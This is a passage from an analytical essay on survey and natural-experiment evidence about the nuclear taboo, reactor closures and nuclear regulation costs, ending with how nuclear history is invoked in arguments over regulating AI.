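About 70 percent of all choices in the newer study were for the ground war. That is more restraint than the earlier study found, but the samples differ too much to show that opinion changed. Disturbingly, more than a fifth of respondents would kill at least 100,000 civilians to save only 100 soldiers in a war the United States was going to win anyway.

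Support also depended on which options people were offered. Among people first offered only the strike that would kill 2 million, 27.6 percent chose it. When the researchers added a strike that would kill 100,000, total support for a nuclear attack rose to 40 percent. One person who preferred the smaller strike called it "kind of like a bargain." A firm taboo against nuclear use should not weaken because people are also shown a deadlier strike.

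People who endorsed at least five of eight punitive views, such as support for the death penalty or the belief that some people deserve to suffer, were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those who endorsed none or one. Women were more willing than men to use nuclear weapons whenever the story included a figure for American deaths, and less willing when it did not, perhaps because they cared more about protecting the troops.

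### What strengthens or weakens the aversion

Other experiments suggest that the horror in the first step is real but depends on what people know. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found that vivid information about the effects of nuclear weapons made Americans less likely to support using them, as did an explicit risk of retaliation. In *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don't Understand the Consequences?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2019), they write that Groves played down the effects of the bomb in 1945 because he feared public outrage would make it unusable. He told a Senate committee that radiation was a pleasant way to die. But people were more likely to support an attack when the President had made the decision, according to the War Prevention Initiative's summary of the experiments.

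Charli Carpenter and Alex Montgomery repeated part of the Iran study in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020). They found that most Americans thought it wrong to target civilians, and that people supported a strike less if the survey first made them think about law or ethics. In an article that Iran Daily reprinted, one of the two researchers cites the survey as a reason to expect Americans to care about civilian deaths in a real war with Iran. In *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* (2025), Sagan and Valentino tested hawkish and dovish messages against each other, because people would hear arguments from both sides in a real crisis.

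Americans do not seem unusual among citizens of nuclear powers. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel for *Kettles of Hawks* (2022) and found considerable support for nuclear use in all four countries, with Israelis the most willing. In *Under the Umbrella* (2022), by contrast, David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Jiyoung Ko found strong aversion in Japan and South Korea to American nuclear use in a war with North Korea. Japan's memory of 1945 may explain the Japanese answers, but South Koreans were averse too, and both countries would be close to any fighting.

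Together, the surveys are strong evidence against the claim that Hiroshima left most people with an unconditional moral rule against using nuclear weapons. They are consistent with a weaker claim, that many people dislike nuclear weapons and will make some sacrifices to avoid using them. This dislike could still matter a great deal, because the case for using a nuclear weapon is not very strong in most crises.

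### From survey answers to presidents

The people who decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, unlike most of the public, have usually spent years learning what the weapons can do and what might follow. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied the records of Cold War games in which American officials and experts acted out crises. He found the players much more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than surveys of the public would suggest. Leaders may also care about opinion abroad. According to a 1950 American strategy paper quoted by Schwartz (2024), Americans would probably support a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, but many would doubt it was a "just war", and such doubts would be more common in Western Europe. A norm against nuclear use could therefore have restrained presidents even if most voters would have forgiven them for breaking it.

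Officials may also be less restrained than the surveys suggest, because the decision may depend on one person. Slovic and McDermott (2026) argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that President Donald Trump had many of the psychological traits that might lead to unwise nuclear use. They were writing about a real war with Iran, which had begun on 28 February with American and Israeli strikes. On 1 September, Nicastro (2026) reported in *Iran War Day 186* that Trump had ruled out using nuclear weapons.

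This is one more case of restraint, but a weak test of the experiments. In the invented war, Iran attacks first and the public has thousands of dead Americans to avenge, whereas American approval of the real war had stayed below 40 percent from the start, according to The Jerusalem Post's *One in three American back US, Iran war*. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object more generally that the usual experiments rely on fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. Respondents know that nobody will die, which could make them more willing to choose the bomb, or could hide how they would feel if a relative were among the 20,000 soldiers. The review essay *Nuclear Shibboleths* calls the evidence from such research impressive but finds theoretical problems that limit how well it can explain why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945.

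An even larger problem is that everyone surveyed lives in a world where Hiroshima happened. The experiments measure how strong the aversion is now, but the claim is about how much weaker it would be if nobody had dropped an atomic bomb on a city, and there is no comparison group from such a world. Even a very strong taboo could have come from somewhere else, such as the hydrogen bomb test of March 1954, whose fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and led to worldwide protests. Tannenwald credits the movement against testing with a large part in creating the taboo. But the protests were strongest in Japan, where people already knew about radiation from Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

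### A good effect and a justification

Even if the bombing prevented a later nuclear war, it would not follow that the bombing was justified. If a drunk driver kills a child and the town then installs a traffic light that saves ten others, the crash had a good effect, but the driver still acted wrongly. Many people also think it is wrong to kill civilians to teach the rest of the world a lesson, however useful the lesson. A strict consequentialist would reject that objection but would still have to ask whether a less deadly act could have taught the same lesson. The demonstration in an uninhabited place that the Franck Report recommended might have done so, though it would have produced no survivor accounts of what being bombed was like.

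Like Teller, Conant hoped for this effect in 1945. Stimson later recalled that Conant had advised using the bomb partly because he thought nothing else would awaken the world to the need to abolish war. So if the effect was real, some people had anticipated it. But neither Teller nor Conant had any evidence that horror at the bombing would discourage later use more than the precedent would encourage it, and many of their colleagues expected the reverse. Events also differed from their hopes, since governments did not abolish war and built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. Nobody could responsibly have ordered the bombing on such a guess, and Stimson publicly defended it as a way to end the war with Japan.

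The physicist Alvin Weinberg, whom Schelling quotes, believed that the bomb had saved both American and Japanese lives. In 1985 he also welcomed what he called the "sanctification of Hiroshima", meaning that the anniversary was coming to resemble a religious holiday. The city still observes it, and at the 81st anniversary the mayor deplored the pursuit of nuclear weapons (Euronews, *Hiroshima marks 81 years since atomic bombing that ended WWII*, 2026). But Weinberg did not extend his argument to Nagasaki. If the world needed one terrible example, Hiroshima had provided it on 6 August. The second bomb fell three days later, before anyone in Washington had seen a photograph taken on the ground.

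## Natural experiments on restricting nuclear power

We cannot observe a world in which Hiroshima was not bombed, but researchers who study civilian nuclear power can often find a real comparison group. Several times since 1979, an accident at one plant has led governments to stop reactors elsewhere while other reactors kept running. Economists have treated these closures as natural experiments and estimated their effects on people's health.

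Opponents of regulation cite the restrictions on nuclear power more than any other part of nuclear history, and some now apply the same argument to AI. They argue that safety rules and public fear limited the use of reactors, that coal and gas supplied the power instead, and that the extra air pollution killed more people than the rules saved. For instance, the Marginal Revolution blog post *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) attributes thousands of deaths to Germany's reactor closures.

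The argument works only if having fewer reactors caused deaths and safety regulation was the reason there were fewer. There is fairly good evidence that closures caused deaths, but much weaker evidence that regulation was why there were fewer reactors.

### The Tennessee Valley in 1985

After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, became much stricter. The Tennessee Valley Authority shut down all three reactors at its Browns Ferry plant in March 1985 and both reactors at its Sequoyah plant that August. Browns Ferry stayed shut for about five years and Sequoyah for about three.

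*Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health* (Severnini, 2014) studies what replaced the power lost when the Tennessee Valley Authority shut down its reactors. The Authority generated nearly all its own power, so the replacement had to come from its other plants. The reactors had produced about 1,800 gigawatt-hours a month, and coal plants replaced essentially all of it. The Paradise coal plant in Kentucky supplied about a quarter of the replacement power.

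Severnini then compared almost 56,000 births in counties with coal plants, from eighteen months before the shutdowns to eighteen months after. To remove any trend that affected the whole region, he subtracted the change in birth weight in counties where the plants' output had hardly changed from the change near the busier plants. Near Paradise, babies were about 134 grams lighter than they would otherwise have been, or 4 percent of the average weight, and arrived almost four days earlier.

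The switch to coal is well established, but the estimated effect on babies relies on data from a single county, so anything else that went wrong there at the same time would look like an effect of coal. The estimate is also surprisingly large. It implies a loss of 11 grams of birth weight for each extra microgram of particles per cubic meter of air, while earlier research suggests roughly 2 to 4. Severnini found no clear effect near the Cumberland plant, where pollution rose by about as much but from a lower level, and inferred that particle concentrations below about 50 micrograms per cubic meter might be safe for infants.

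### Japan after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors to melt down at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Over the next few years Japan stopped all its other reactors, which had supplied about 30 percent of its electricity. Power companies bought fossil fuels instead and raised electricity prices by as much as 38 percent in some regions and much less in others.

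Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, used these differences to study deaths in very cold weather, when people worried about their bills may underheat their homes. They estimated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities with 28 percent of Japan's population. If people elsewhere reacted the same way, the national total was about 4,600. The evacuation around Fukushima killed about 1,230 people, many of them old or ill, and radiation has killed far fewer. Neidell and colleagues therefore concluded that stopping the reactors contributed to more deaths than the accident did.

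Japan's government needed a different comparison, because no decision about the other reactors could undo the deaths from the evacuation. It needed to compare the deaths from higher prices with the deaths from any further accident that stopping the reactors would prevent.

The conclusion probably still holds after this correction. If running the reactors for those years carried a 5 percent chance of another accident as deadly as Fukushima, which seems high, then stopping them saved about 60 lives on average, far fewer than 1,280. But the deaths also depended on who paid for the fuel, and a government that stopped the reactors could have avoided many of them by paying for poor households' heating.

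### How economists estimated the deaths in Germany

Not long before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany's government had agreed to let its newest reactors run into the 2030s. Within days of the accident, it took eight older reactors offline and never let them restart. It had closed ten of its seventeen reactors by the end of 2017, and the last three shut in April 2023. The accident changed nothing about the German reactors themselves, which makes this an unusually clean natural experiment.

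The best-known estimate of the deaths comes from Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They first calculated that Germany lost 53.2 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year, assuming that the closed reactors would have run at 80 percent of capacity.

To find out which plants replaced the closed reactors, Jarvis and colleagues trained a computer model on about 4.5 million hourly records of how individual power plants had responded to demand, fuel prices, weather and other conditions. They then ran the model twice for 2010 to 2017, once with the closures and once as if the reactors had kept running. The table gives the results by fuel, as Winters set them out in *The Unintended Consequences*. For deaths, I give the difference between the two runs for each fuel.

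| Source of electricity | With the closures (terawatt-hours a year) | Without them | Difference | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 86.2 | 139.4 | −53.2 | |
| Hard coal | 118.3 | 89.8 | +28.5 | 905 |
| Lignite (brown coal) | 160.4 | 154.3 | +6.1 | 155 |
| Gas | 39.8 | 31.6 | +8.2 | 73 |
| Oil | 11.1 | 10.7 | +0.4 | 9 |
| Net imports | −17.2 | −27.4 | +10.2 | Not counted |

They estimated the added pollution by multiplying each plant's extra output by its recorded emissions rate. Sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and particles from German power plants each rose by about 12 percent. To estimate the resulting deaths, they used earlier estimates of the harm per ton of pollution from about 400 large European coal plants, applying to each plant the figure for the nearest of these. The total is about 1,140 extra deaths a year, or 21 for each terawatt-hour of lost nuclear power.

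The last step is the least certain. The figures for harm per ton come from *Last Gasp* (2018), a report by groups campaigning against coal. As a check, Jarvis and colleagues used readings from pollution monitors near the plants and counted only people living within 20 kilometers. This roughly halved the estimated damage, which would mean about 540 deaths a year. They prefer the higher figure because pollution travels much farther than that.

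The working paper put the total cost of the closures at about $12 billion a year, mostly from these deaths. Jarvis and colleagues revised this to €3–8 billion in the journal version. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) adds that the switch to coal and imports lasted through 2019, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables. The number of deaths is therefore uncertain, but only a very large error would bring it near zero. Campaigners for nuclear power give higher totals. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) estimates 24,000 deaths by March 2026, whereas 1,140 a year for fifteen years would be about 17,000.

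### Reactors that nobody built

Closures affect reactors that already exist, but the larger claim is about reactors that countries would have built if people had feared them less. It is much harder to establish what would have happened in that case.

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) compared countries before and after the accident and found an immediate and lasting drop in the growth of nuclear power, mainly in democracies. An earlier version, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), found that the slowdown was greater in democracies with large reserves of fossil fuels.

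Makarin and colleagues suspect that the fossil-fuel industry took advantage of the fear. In the United States, its campaign contributions increased after Chernobyl, and members of Congress who received them voted against nuclear power more often than before. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. They did not become more likely to speak about other safety issues, so a general concern for public safety is unlikely to explain the change.

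Using satellite measurements of pollution from 2000 to 2020, they estimate that the slowdown caused the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States. They warn against taking the global figure literally, and a rough check of the American figure supports their caution. Spread over 38 years, the American loss is about 3.7 million years of life annually, or 370,000 deaths a year if each death takes away ten years of life. Goodkind and colleagues (2019) attributed only about 107,000 American deaths in 2011 to fine particles from all human sources, including cars and farms.

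When the Chernobyl accident happened in 1986, American utilities had ordered no reactors since 1978. They eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973, so those that opened in the 1980s came from older orders. Without new orders, construction would have ended around 1990 even if Chernobyl had never happened. The timing is therefore also a problem for Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), which credits Chernobyl with ending reactor construction in the United States. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) treats the accident as only one of several causes.

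In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009, while causing about 4,900. This estimate comes from a model, not a natural experiment. They multiplied the electricity that reactors produced by the average number of deaths per unit of electricity from fossil fuels, assuming that coal would have replaced nearly all of the nuclear power. If gas had replaced half of it, the same method would give a little over 1 million prevented deaths.

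Even the lower number is far larger than 4,900, which is good evidence that nuclear power saved lives. But those reactors operated under safety rules, so the death toll is consistent both with the critics' argument that such a safe technology never needed the rules and with the defenders' argument that the rules made it safe.

### Whether regulation was to blame

All these studies compare more nuclear power with less, and none compares strict safety rules with looser ones. Germany's government closed reactors that its own regulators had allowed to operate, and it did so without any cost-benefit assessment, according to the Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*. Even if this was a terrible decision, German reactors may still have needed every safety rule they had.

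The Tennessee Valley case is the closest to a test of safety regulation, because inspections led to the shutdowns. But the inspectors had found real problems, including 652 violations at Browns Ferry between 1981 and 1984. At Sequoyah, a contractor the Authority had hired to prepare for an inspection reported that the reactors could not be safely shut down in an accident. Earlier, in 1975, a worker at Browns Ferry who was using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling.

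Severnini measured the harm to babies from shutting down the reactors, but not the benefit to the public of avoiding the risk of running them in that condition. The Authority could also have fixed the problems earlier, which would have satisfied the inspectors without burning more coal.

The harm also depended on the rules for coal. Severnini points out that replacing nuclear power with coal damages health only if the coal plants are allowed to pollute more. If the Paradise plant had had good filters, the same shutdown might have done little harm. The evidence therefore supports stricter rules for coal at least as well as looser rules for reactors. It is mainly evidence against regulating one source of electricity much more strictly than another that does more damage.

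Regulation may even have helped the industry to grow. The civilian commission that Congress created in 1946 later both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics thought it could not do both honestly, and in 1974 Congress gave the regulatory role to the new NRC. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that people came to associate nuclear accidents with corruption and secrecy, and that building reactors requires lasting public confidence. If that is right, weaker regulation could have led to fewer reactors, especially if it had allowed another accident. Nobody has measured this effect, but leaving it out means assuming it is zero.

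### Why reactors became so expensive

Regulation could still have done most of its harm by making new reactors too expensive to build. American reactors did become more expensive. After Three Mile Island, the NRC imposed many new requirements, often on plants already half finished, so builders had to tear out and redo work.

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016). Costs rose sharply in the United States, especially for reactors under construction during the Three Mile Island accident. They rose more slowly in France and fell in South Korea. Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear power does not inevitably become more expensive, and that national policy and experience greatly affect its cost.

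Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler objected in a reply the next year that the study used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction. They also doubted the South Korean figures, which came from the industry and had not been independently audited, and thought that including small early demonstration reactors distorted the trend.

The objection about interest is important. For example, suppose a plant has an overnight cost of $5 billion, which its owner borrows and spends at a steady rate.

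| Interest rate | Total cost if construction takes 5 years | Total cost if it takes 12 years | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | $5.5 billion | $6.4 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 10 percent | $6.5 billion | $9.7 billion | $3.2 billion |

A seven-year delay costs more than three times as much at the higher rate. American interest rates were well above 10 percent around 1980, just as the new safety requirements were slowing construction. It makes little sense to divide the extra $3.2 billion between the delay and the interest rate, because each increased the cost added by the other.

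Demand for electricity also fell short of forecasts. American electricity use had grown by about 7 percent a year, which doubles it every ten years, and utilities had ordered reactors expecting this to continue. After the oil crisis of 1973, growth fell by more than half, and many utilities no longer needed the plants they had ordered. They began cancelling orders well before Three Mile Island, and would have cancelled some under any safety rules.

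The most detailed study of American costs is *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues. They traced how each component of a plant's cost had changed. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as engineering services and supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that. At recent plants, workers were up to thirteen times less productive than the industry had expected.

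Regulation may cause some of these soft costs, since workers waiting for an inspector or a revised drawing are not productive. But poor management causes the same delays. The two reactors that opened at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost more than $30 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion. Their builders started before the detailed design was complete and had little recent experience of building reactors.

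Local politics also seems to affect construction costs. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that nuclear plants, but not coal plants, cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics. This suggests that opponents raised the cost of nuclear plants, though it does not show how much of the increase came from useful safety improvements.

The evidence suggests that regulation was a substantial cause of higher American reactor costs, particularly when requirements changed during construction. It does not support the claim that regulation alone stopped the United States from building reactors. A country with the same safety standards but stable rules, standard designs and experienced builders might have paid much less.

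### Accidents, waste and weapons

Fewer reactors also mean fewer accidents, less waste and less material that someone could use in a bomb. Makarin and colleagues say they could not measure the safety benefit, because meltdowns are rare and vary so much in the damage they do. But they found that countries that stopped building reactors kept old ones running past their planned retirement dates, and that those reactors had more incidents, so the slowdown may also have made accidents more likely.

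Jarvis and colleagues valued the benefit of avoiding nuclear accidents and waste in Germany at only about $0.2 billion a year, using $3 per megawatt-hour, a typical figure from earlier research. They also asked how likely an accident would have to be to justify the closures. They estimated that the closures cost $12 billion a year, or about $250 billion over 21 years, and a high estimate of the cost of the Fukushima accident is $750 billion. The closures would therefore break even if they prevented a one-in-three chance of such an accident in Germany over that period.

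The real chance was almost certainly far lower. One estimate they cite gives a 50 percent chance of an accident on that scale somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of the world's reactors, so even the pessimistic end of that range implies only about a 1 percent chance of such an accident there in 21 years. With the lowest cost in the published version, the closures would break even at a chance of roughly one in ten, which is still far above 1 percent.

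Counting deaths instead of money gives a similar answer. Estimates of Chernobyl's eventual death toll vary widely. Cardis and colleagues (2006) expected about 16,000 cancer deaths in Europe by 2065. To balance 1,140 deaths a year from air pollution, the closures would have to prevent an accident that deadly about every fourteen years in Germany alone.

Both sides of this comparison add up very small risks across very large numbers of people. Regulators usually assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, with no safe level. Most of the predicted Chernobyl deaths depend on this assumption, called the linear no-threshold model. The German estimate makes a similar assumption about air pollution. If Severnini were right about a safe level of particles, many of the deaths in the German estimate would have to be removed, though large studies of adults have found harm at quite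 low levels of pollution. Someone who rejects the assumption for radiation but accepts it for air pollution needs to explain why the evidence is different.

Besides causing deaths, a nuclear accident can take a great deal of labor and money to deal with. The Soviet Union and its successors needed more than 500,000 people to respond to Chernobyl, and in 1991 the response took up 22 percent of the national budget of Belarus. Nuclear waste will also stay dangerous for thousands of years, so the value of avoiding it depends heavily on how much weight one gives people in the distant future.

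None of these studies accounts for the spread of nuclear weapons. A world with many more reactors might have had more countries with the skills and material to make a bomb, although Fuhrmann and Miller disagree about how strong that connection is. The omission matters little for Germany, which already had a nuclear industry and no weapons program, but it matters much more for the 318 million years of life that Makarin and colleagues attribute to the worldwide slowdown. A small increase in the chance of nuclear war could cancel a large benefit from cleaner air, and no natural experiment can measure that increase.

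### American rules since 2025

The American government has largely accepted the argument that nuclear regulation became too cautious. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to revise its mission statement to say that the agency would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. On 23 May 2025 President Trump went much further in an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. In it he blamed the agency for trying to protect Americans from remote risks without considering how this caution harmed them.

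The order required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within eighteen months and to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. It also required the agency to reconsider the linear no-threshold model. The rules at the time limited the dose from a licensed plant to 1 millisievert a year for members of the public and 50 for workers. Operators also had to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below these limits. Critics say this second requirement has no stopping point, because an operator can nearly always reduce a dose a little more by spending more money. The NRC had considered the same criticisms in 2021 and kept the model.

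Some changes came quickly. In January 2026 the Department of Energy, which authorizes some test reactors itself, dropped the "as low as reasonably achievable" requirement from its own rules. The NRC also adopted a new licensing framework in 2026, Part 53, which suits reactors that are not cooled by ordinary water. Congress had asked for it in 2019, well before Trump's order. Licensing was already getting faster under the old rules. In December 2025 the NRC finished its safety review of a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming about eighteen months after accepting the application.

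Opponents worry about the NRC's independence. Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025, and the order requires the agency to work with the White House on its new rules. If public confidence depends on an independent regulator, the reform could eventually hurt the industry it is meant to help.

The research on closures gives only limited support to these reforms. It supports keeping safe reactors open and considering air pollution in decisions about them. The research on costs supports stable rules and faster decisions. Neither body of research shows that higher radiation limits would make reactors much cheaper, or how many accidents the old limits prevented. No reactor that the NRC has licensed under the new rules has operated yet, so it will be years before anyone can compare the cost or safety of such reactors with that of older plants.

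### How far these methods reach

Natural experiments have measured the effects of nuclear policy better than any other method, but only the effects that appear fairly soon and fairly nearby. Severnini's data end eighteen months after the shutdowns. The babies in the study are now about forty, and we cannot tell from their birth weights alone whether the extra coal smoke affected their adult lives.

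The German data stop in 2019. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Germany was importing 55 percent of its natural gas from Russia, according to Deschenes. The invasion would have made the closed reactors much more valuable, but the estimate of €3 billion to €8 billion a year does not include that added value.

Other late effects could have the opposite effect. After deciding to close its reactors, Germany raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30 to 35 percent. If the extra demand helped to make solar panels cheaper, people in India or Kenya may have benefited. A comparison of German power plants with and without the closures would not measure that benefit. The extra carbon dioxide, about 36 million tons a year, also affects the whole world and will stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Jarvis and colleagues could include it only by assuming a price of $50 a ton.

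These estimates also come too late to inform the first decision. Germany's government took eight reactors offline within days of the Fukushima accident, and Jarvis and colleagues released their working paper almost nine years later.

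## Nuclear history as evidence in arguments over AI regulation

The research on closed reactors came too late to help Germany's government in 2011, but people deciding how to regulate AI can use it, along with the rest of atomic energy's history since 1945. They cite that history constantly. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) writes that analysts have compared AI to more than fifty things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, and that the comparison to nuclear weapons appears to have prevailed. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Both people who want to restrain AI and people who think restraint would be a disaster cite the same history.

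### How officials and experts draw lessons from history

In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) asked whether historical comparisons shape decisions about war or only help leaders justify them. He used interviews and declassified documents to study President Lyndon Johnson's decisions in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and then to send large numbers of troops to South Vietnam. If analogies served only to justify decisions to the public, officials would have had little use for them in private, and the analogies would not help explain which option Johnson chose.

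Officials used historical analogies a great deal in private, and their favorite was the Korean War. That analogy explains Johnson's choice in Vietnam better than a general wish to contain communism does, since containment could have justified anything from a few more advisers to an all-out attack on the North. Korea seemed to show that American troops could save a southern ally from a communist northern neighbor, but also that China would join in if they came too close to its border. Johnson sent troops but held back from the heaviest attacks on North Vietnam.

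According to Khong, leaders use an analogy to judge what kind of problem they face, how much is at stake, what to do about it, whether that response will work, whether it is morally right and what could go wrong. A leader who accepts the comparison gets all these answers at once, without checking any of them against the new case. George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, checked the analogy between Korea and Vietnam in a memorandum of October 1964, but he persuaded almost nobody. He pointed out that in Korea the United States had had a United Nations mandate, a stable government to support and an open invasion to repel, and that it had none of these in Vietnam.

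Gavan Duffy, a political scientist, criticized Khong's book for neglecting the circumstances that constrain leaders. In *The Agent–Structure Debate and America's Vietnam Options*, Khong (2002) replied that Duffy had not judged the book by the outcomes it set out to explain. They disagree about how much analogies mattered, but Khong's argument doesn't require analogies to have mattered more than everything else.

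Johnson also had in mind Munich, where Britain let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) quotes a note Johnson wrote to himself while deciding on Vietnam: "To give in = another Munich." People who cite Munich usually assume that a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler and avoided the Second World War. Nobody can prove this, and Khong thinks that is part of the analogy's appeal, because anyone who uses it can decide what would have happened. Bertrand Russell relied on the same assumption when he proposed threatening the Soviet Union.

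Scholars show similar habits even when they have no wartime decision to make. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) asked professional observers of world politics to judge "close-call" counterfactuals, in which a small change sends history in a very different direction. In one, Kennedy follows his more hawkish advisers in October 1962 and the Cuban missile crisis turns into a nuclear war. Tetlock and Lebow also measured how much each expert disliked leaving questions open and how firmly each believed in a covering law, a general rule that explains many cases, such as the rule that nuclear deterrence keeps the peace.

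Experts who believed firmly in a rule and liked closure were more likely to reject stories that conflicted with it. They could say that Kennedy would never have taken that advice, that the Soviets would have backed down if he had, or that both sides would have stopped fighting before anyone used a nuclear weapon. Each of these claims may be true, but the experts' general beliefs helped to predict which stories they would find implausible.

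Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that experts welcomed the idea that their failed forecasts had almost come true but rejected the idea that their correct ones had almost been wrong. In a related experiment, *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Possible Pasts and Probable Futures* (1999), Tetlock asked specialists on the Soviet Union to imagine that historians had found new evidence in the Kremlin archives. The specialists found more fault with the research when its conclusion went against their views, even when the methods were the same. New evidence from Moscow might therefore not settle the argument over how Stalin would have answered Stimson.

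Tetlock and Lebow also tested whether imagining alternatives could change people's minds. Experts estimated the chances, at successive points in the missile crisis, that it would end peacefully and that it would end more violently. Those who considered the violent endings in detail, separating local from wider fighting and conventional from nuclear war, gave those endings higher chances. Many were surprised by their own estimates, which suggests that their prior theories did not fully determine their judgments. But their estimates for peace and violence now tended to add up to more than 100 percent.

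An expert might put the chance of any violent ending at 10 percent but, when asked about the four combinations separately, find 6, 5, 4 and 3 percent reasonable. Those add up to 18 percent, though the expert has learned nothing new about 1962. Considering alternatives in great detail makes everything look as if it had nearly happened, while refusing to consider them makes history look like proof of one's own theory. Tetlock and Lebow think good judgment means balancing the two.

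These experts were judging events they had studied for years. People who argue about AI are mostly drawing on a field outside their own, and they can choose among many more episodes, so we should expect their views of AI to influence which lesson they find.

### The argument for control

The case for controlling AI usually draws on weapons. It goes roughly like this:

1. Atomic weapons endangered everyone, and advanced AI may do so too.
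2. Rival governments nevertheless managed to put atomic energy under some international rules.
3. Their first attempt failed in the 1940s, and the price was an arms race.
4. Governments should therefore agree on rules for AI early, before a race makes agreement harder.

Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, relied on the second premise when he told the Senate in May 2023 that the IAEA was a precedent for regulating AI. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) defends the comparison and calls for something like a disarmament treaty between the United States and China, though it says the attempt will probably fail. One reason it gives comes from the historian Niall Ferguson, who sees two races under way, one between companies and one between countries. He thinks governments cannot control the first until they settle the second.

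The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, gives a good reply to the second premise in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. She argues that it is too simple to say, as the usual story does, that Hiroshima shocked world leaders into stopping the spread of the bomb. Several of the people involved believed that they could not stop the spread, and the agency did not open until twelve years after the bombing. When Eisenhower proposed it, he also wanted to draw attention away from the military uses of atomic energy and to shape the new world order. Governments adopted the rules they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available.

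The history shows that rivals who distrust each other can reach an agreement, but not that they will reach it quickly or that it will be strong enough. Delay or weakness could matter a great deal for AI. A twelve-year wait was tolerable for atomic energy because few countries could build a bomb in that time.

The third premise is weaker. The arms race can be blamed on the failure of the 1946 talks only if they could have succeeded, and Zaidi and Dafoe found more than enough reasons for them to fail. But their finding does not show that talks about AI must fail. Stalin and his plants have no exact counterpart today, and governments that could not agree in 1946 did agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Someone who wants early talks on AI can therefore drop the third premise and argue that talking early has little downside, although Zaidi and Dafoe list some real drawbacks.

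A version of the argument for domestic regulation draws on nuclear power stations. *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* notes that nuclear plant operators need a license and must follow their regulator's safety guidelines. In Britain they also have a legal duty to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Altman complained that the European Union's AI Act, which is far lighter than these rules, would be "over-regulating", although AI companies that compare their products to nuclear weapons might be expected to welcome rules like those for nuclear plants.

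The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it does not show that the rules would work. Reactor regulators know a lot about how reactors fail, and can ask an operator to show that the cooling system will still work if a pipe breaks. Before AI regulators could refuse a company a license, they would have to decide what it must demonstrate.

### The argument from nuclear power

Opponents of strict AI regulation prefer to cite the history of nuclear reactors. Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, made a well-known version of this argument in *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023. Some critics wanted chatbots like OpenAI's GPT models withdrawn from public use. Aaronson recalled that the campaigners who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s felt certain they were saving the world. He argued that they made reactors ever more expensive, which forced greater reliance on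 fossil fuels and so helped cause today's climate crisis.

If he is right, this was a perverse effect in the strict sense, at least for campaigners who wanted to protect the environment. The studies of reactor closures support part of his argument, since fossil fuels replaced much of the lost power. They give less support to the claim that campaigners and regulators were the main reason for the expense, because high interest rates and weak demand also stopped American construction.

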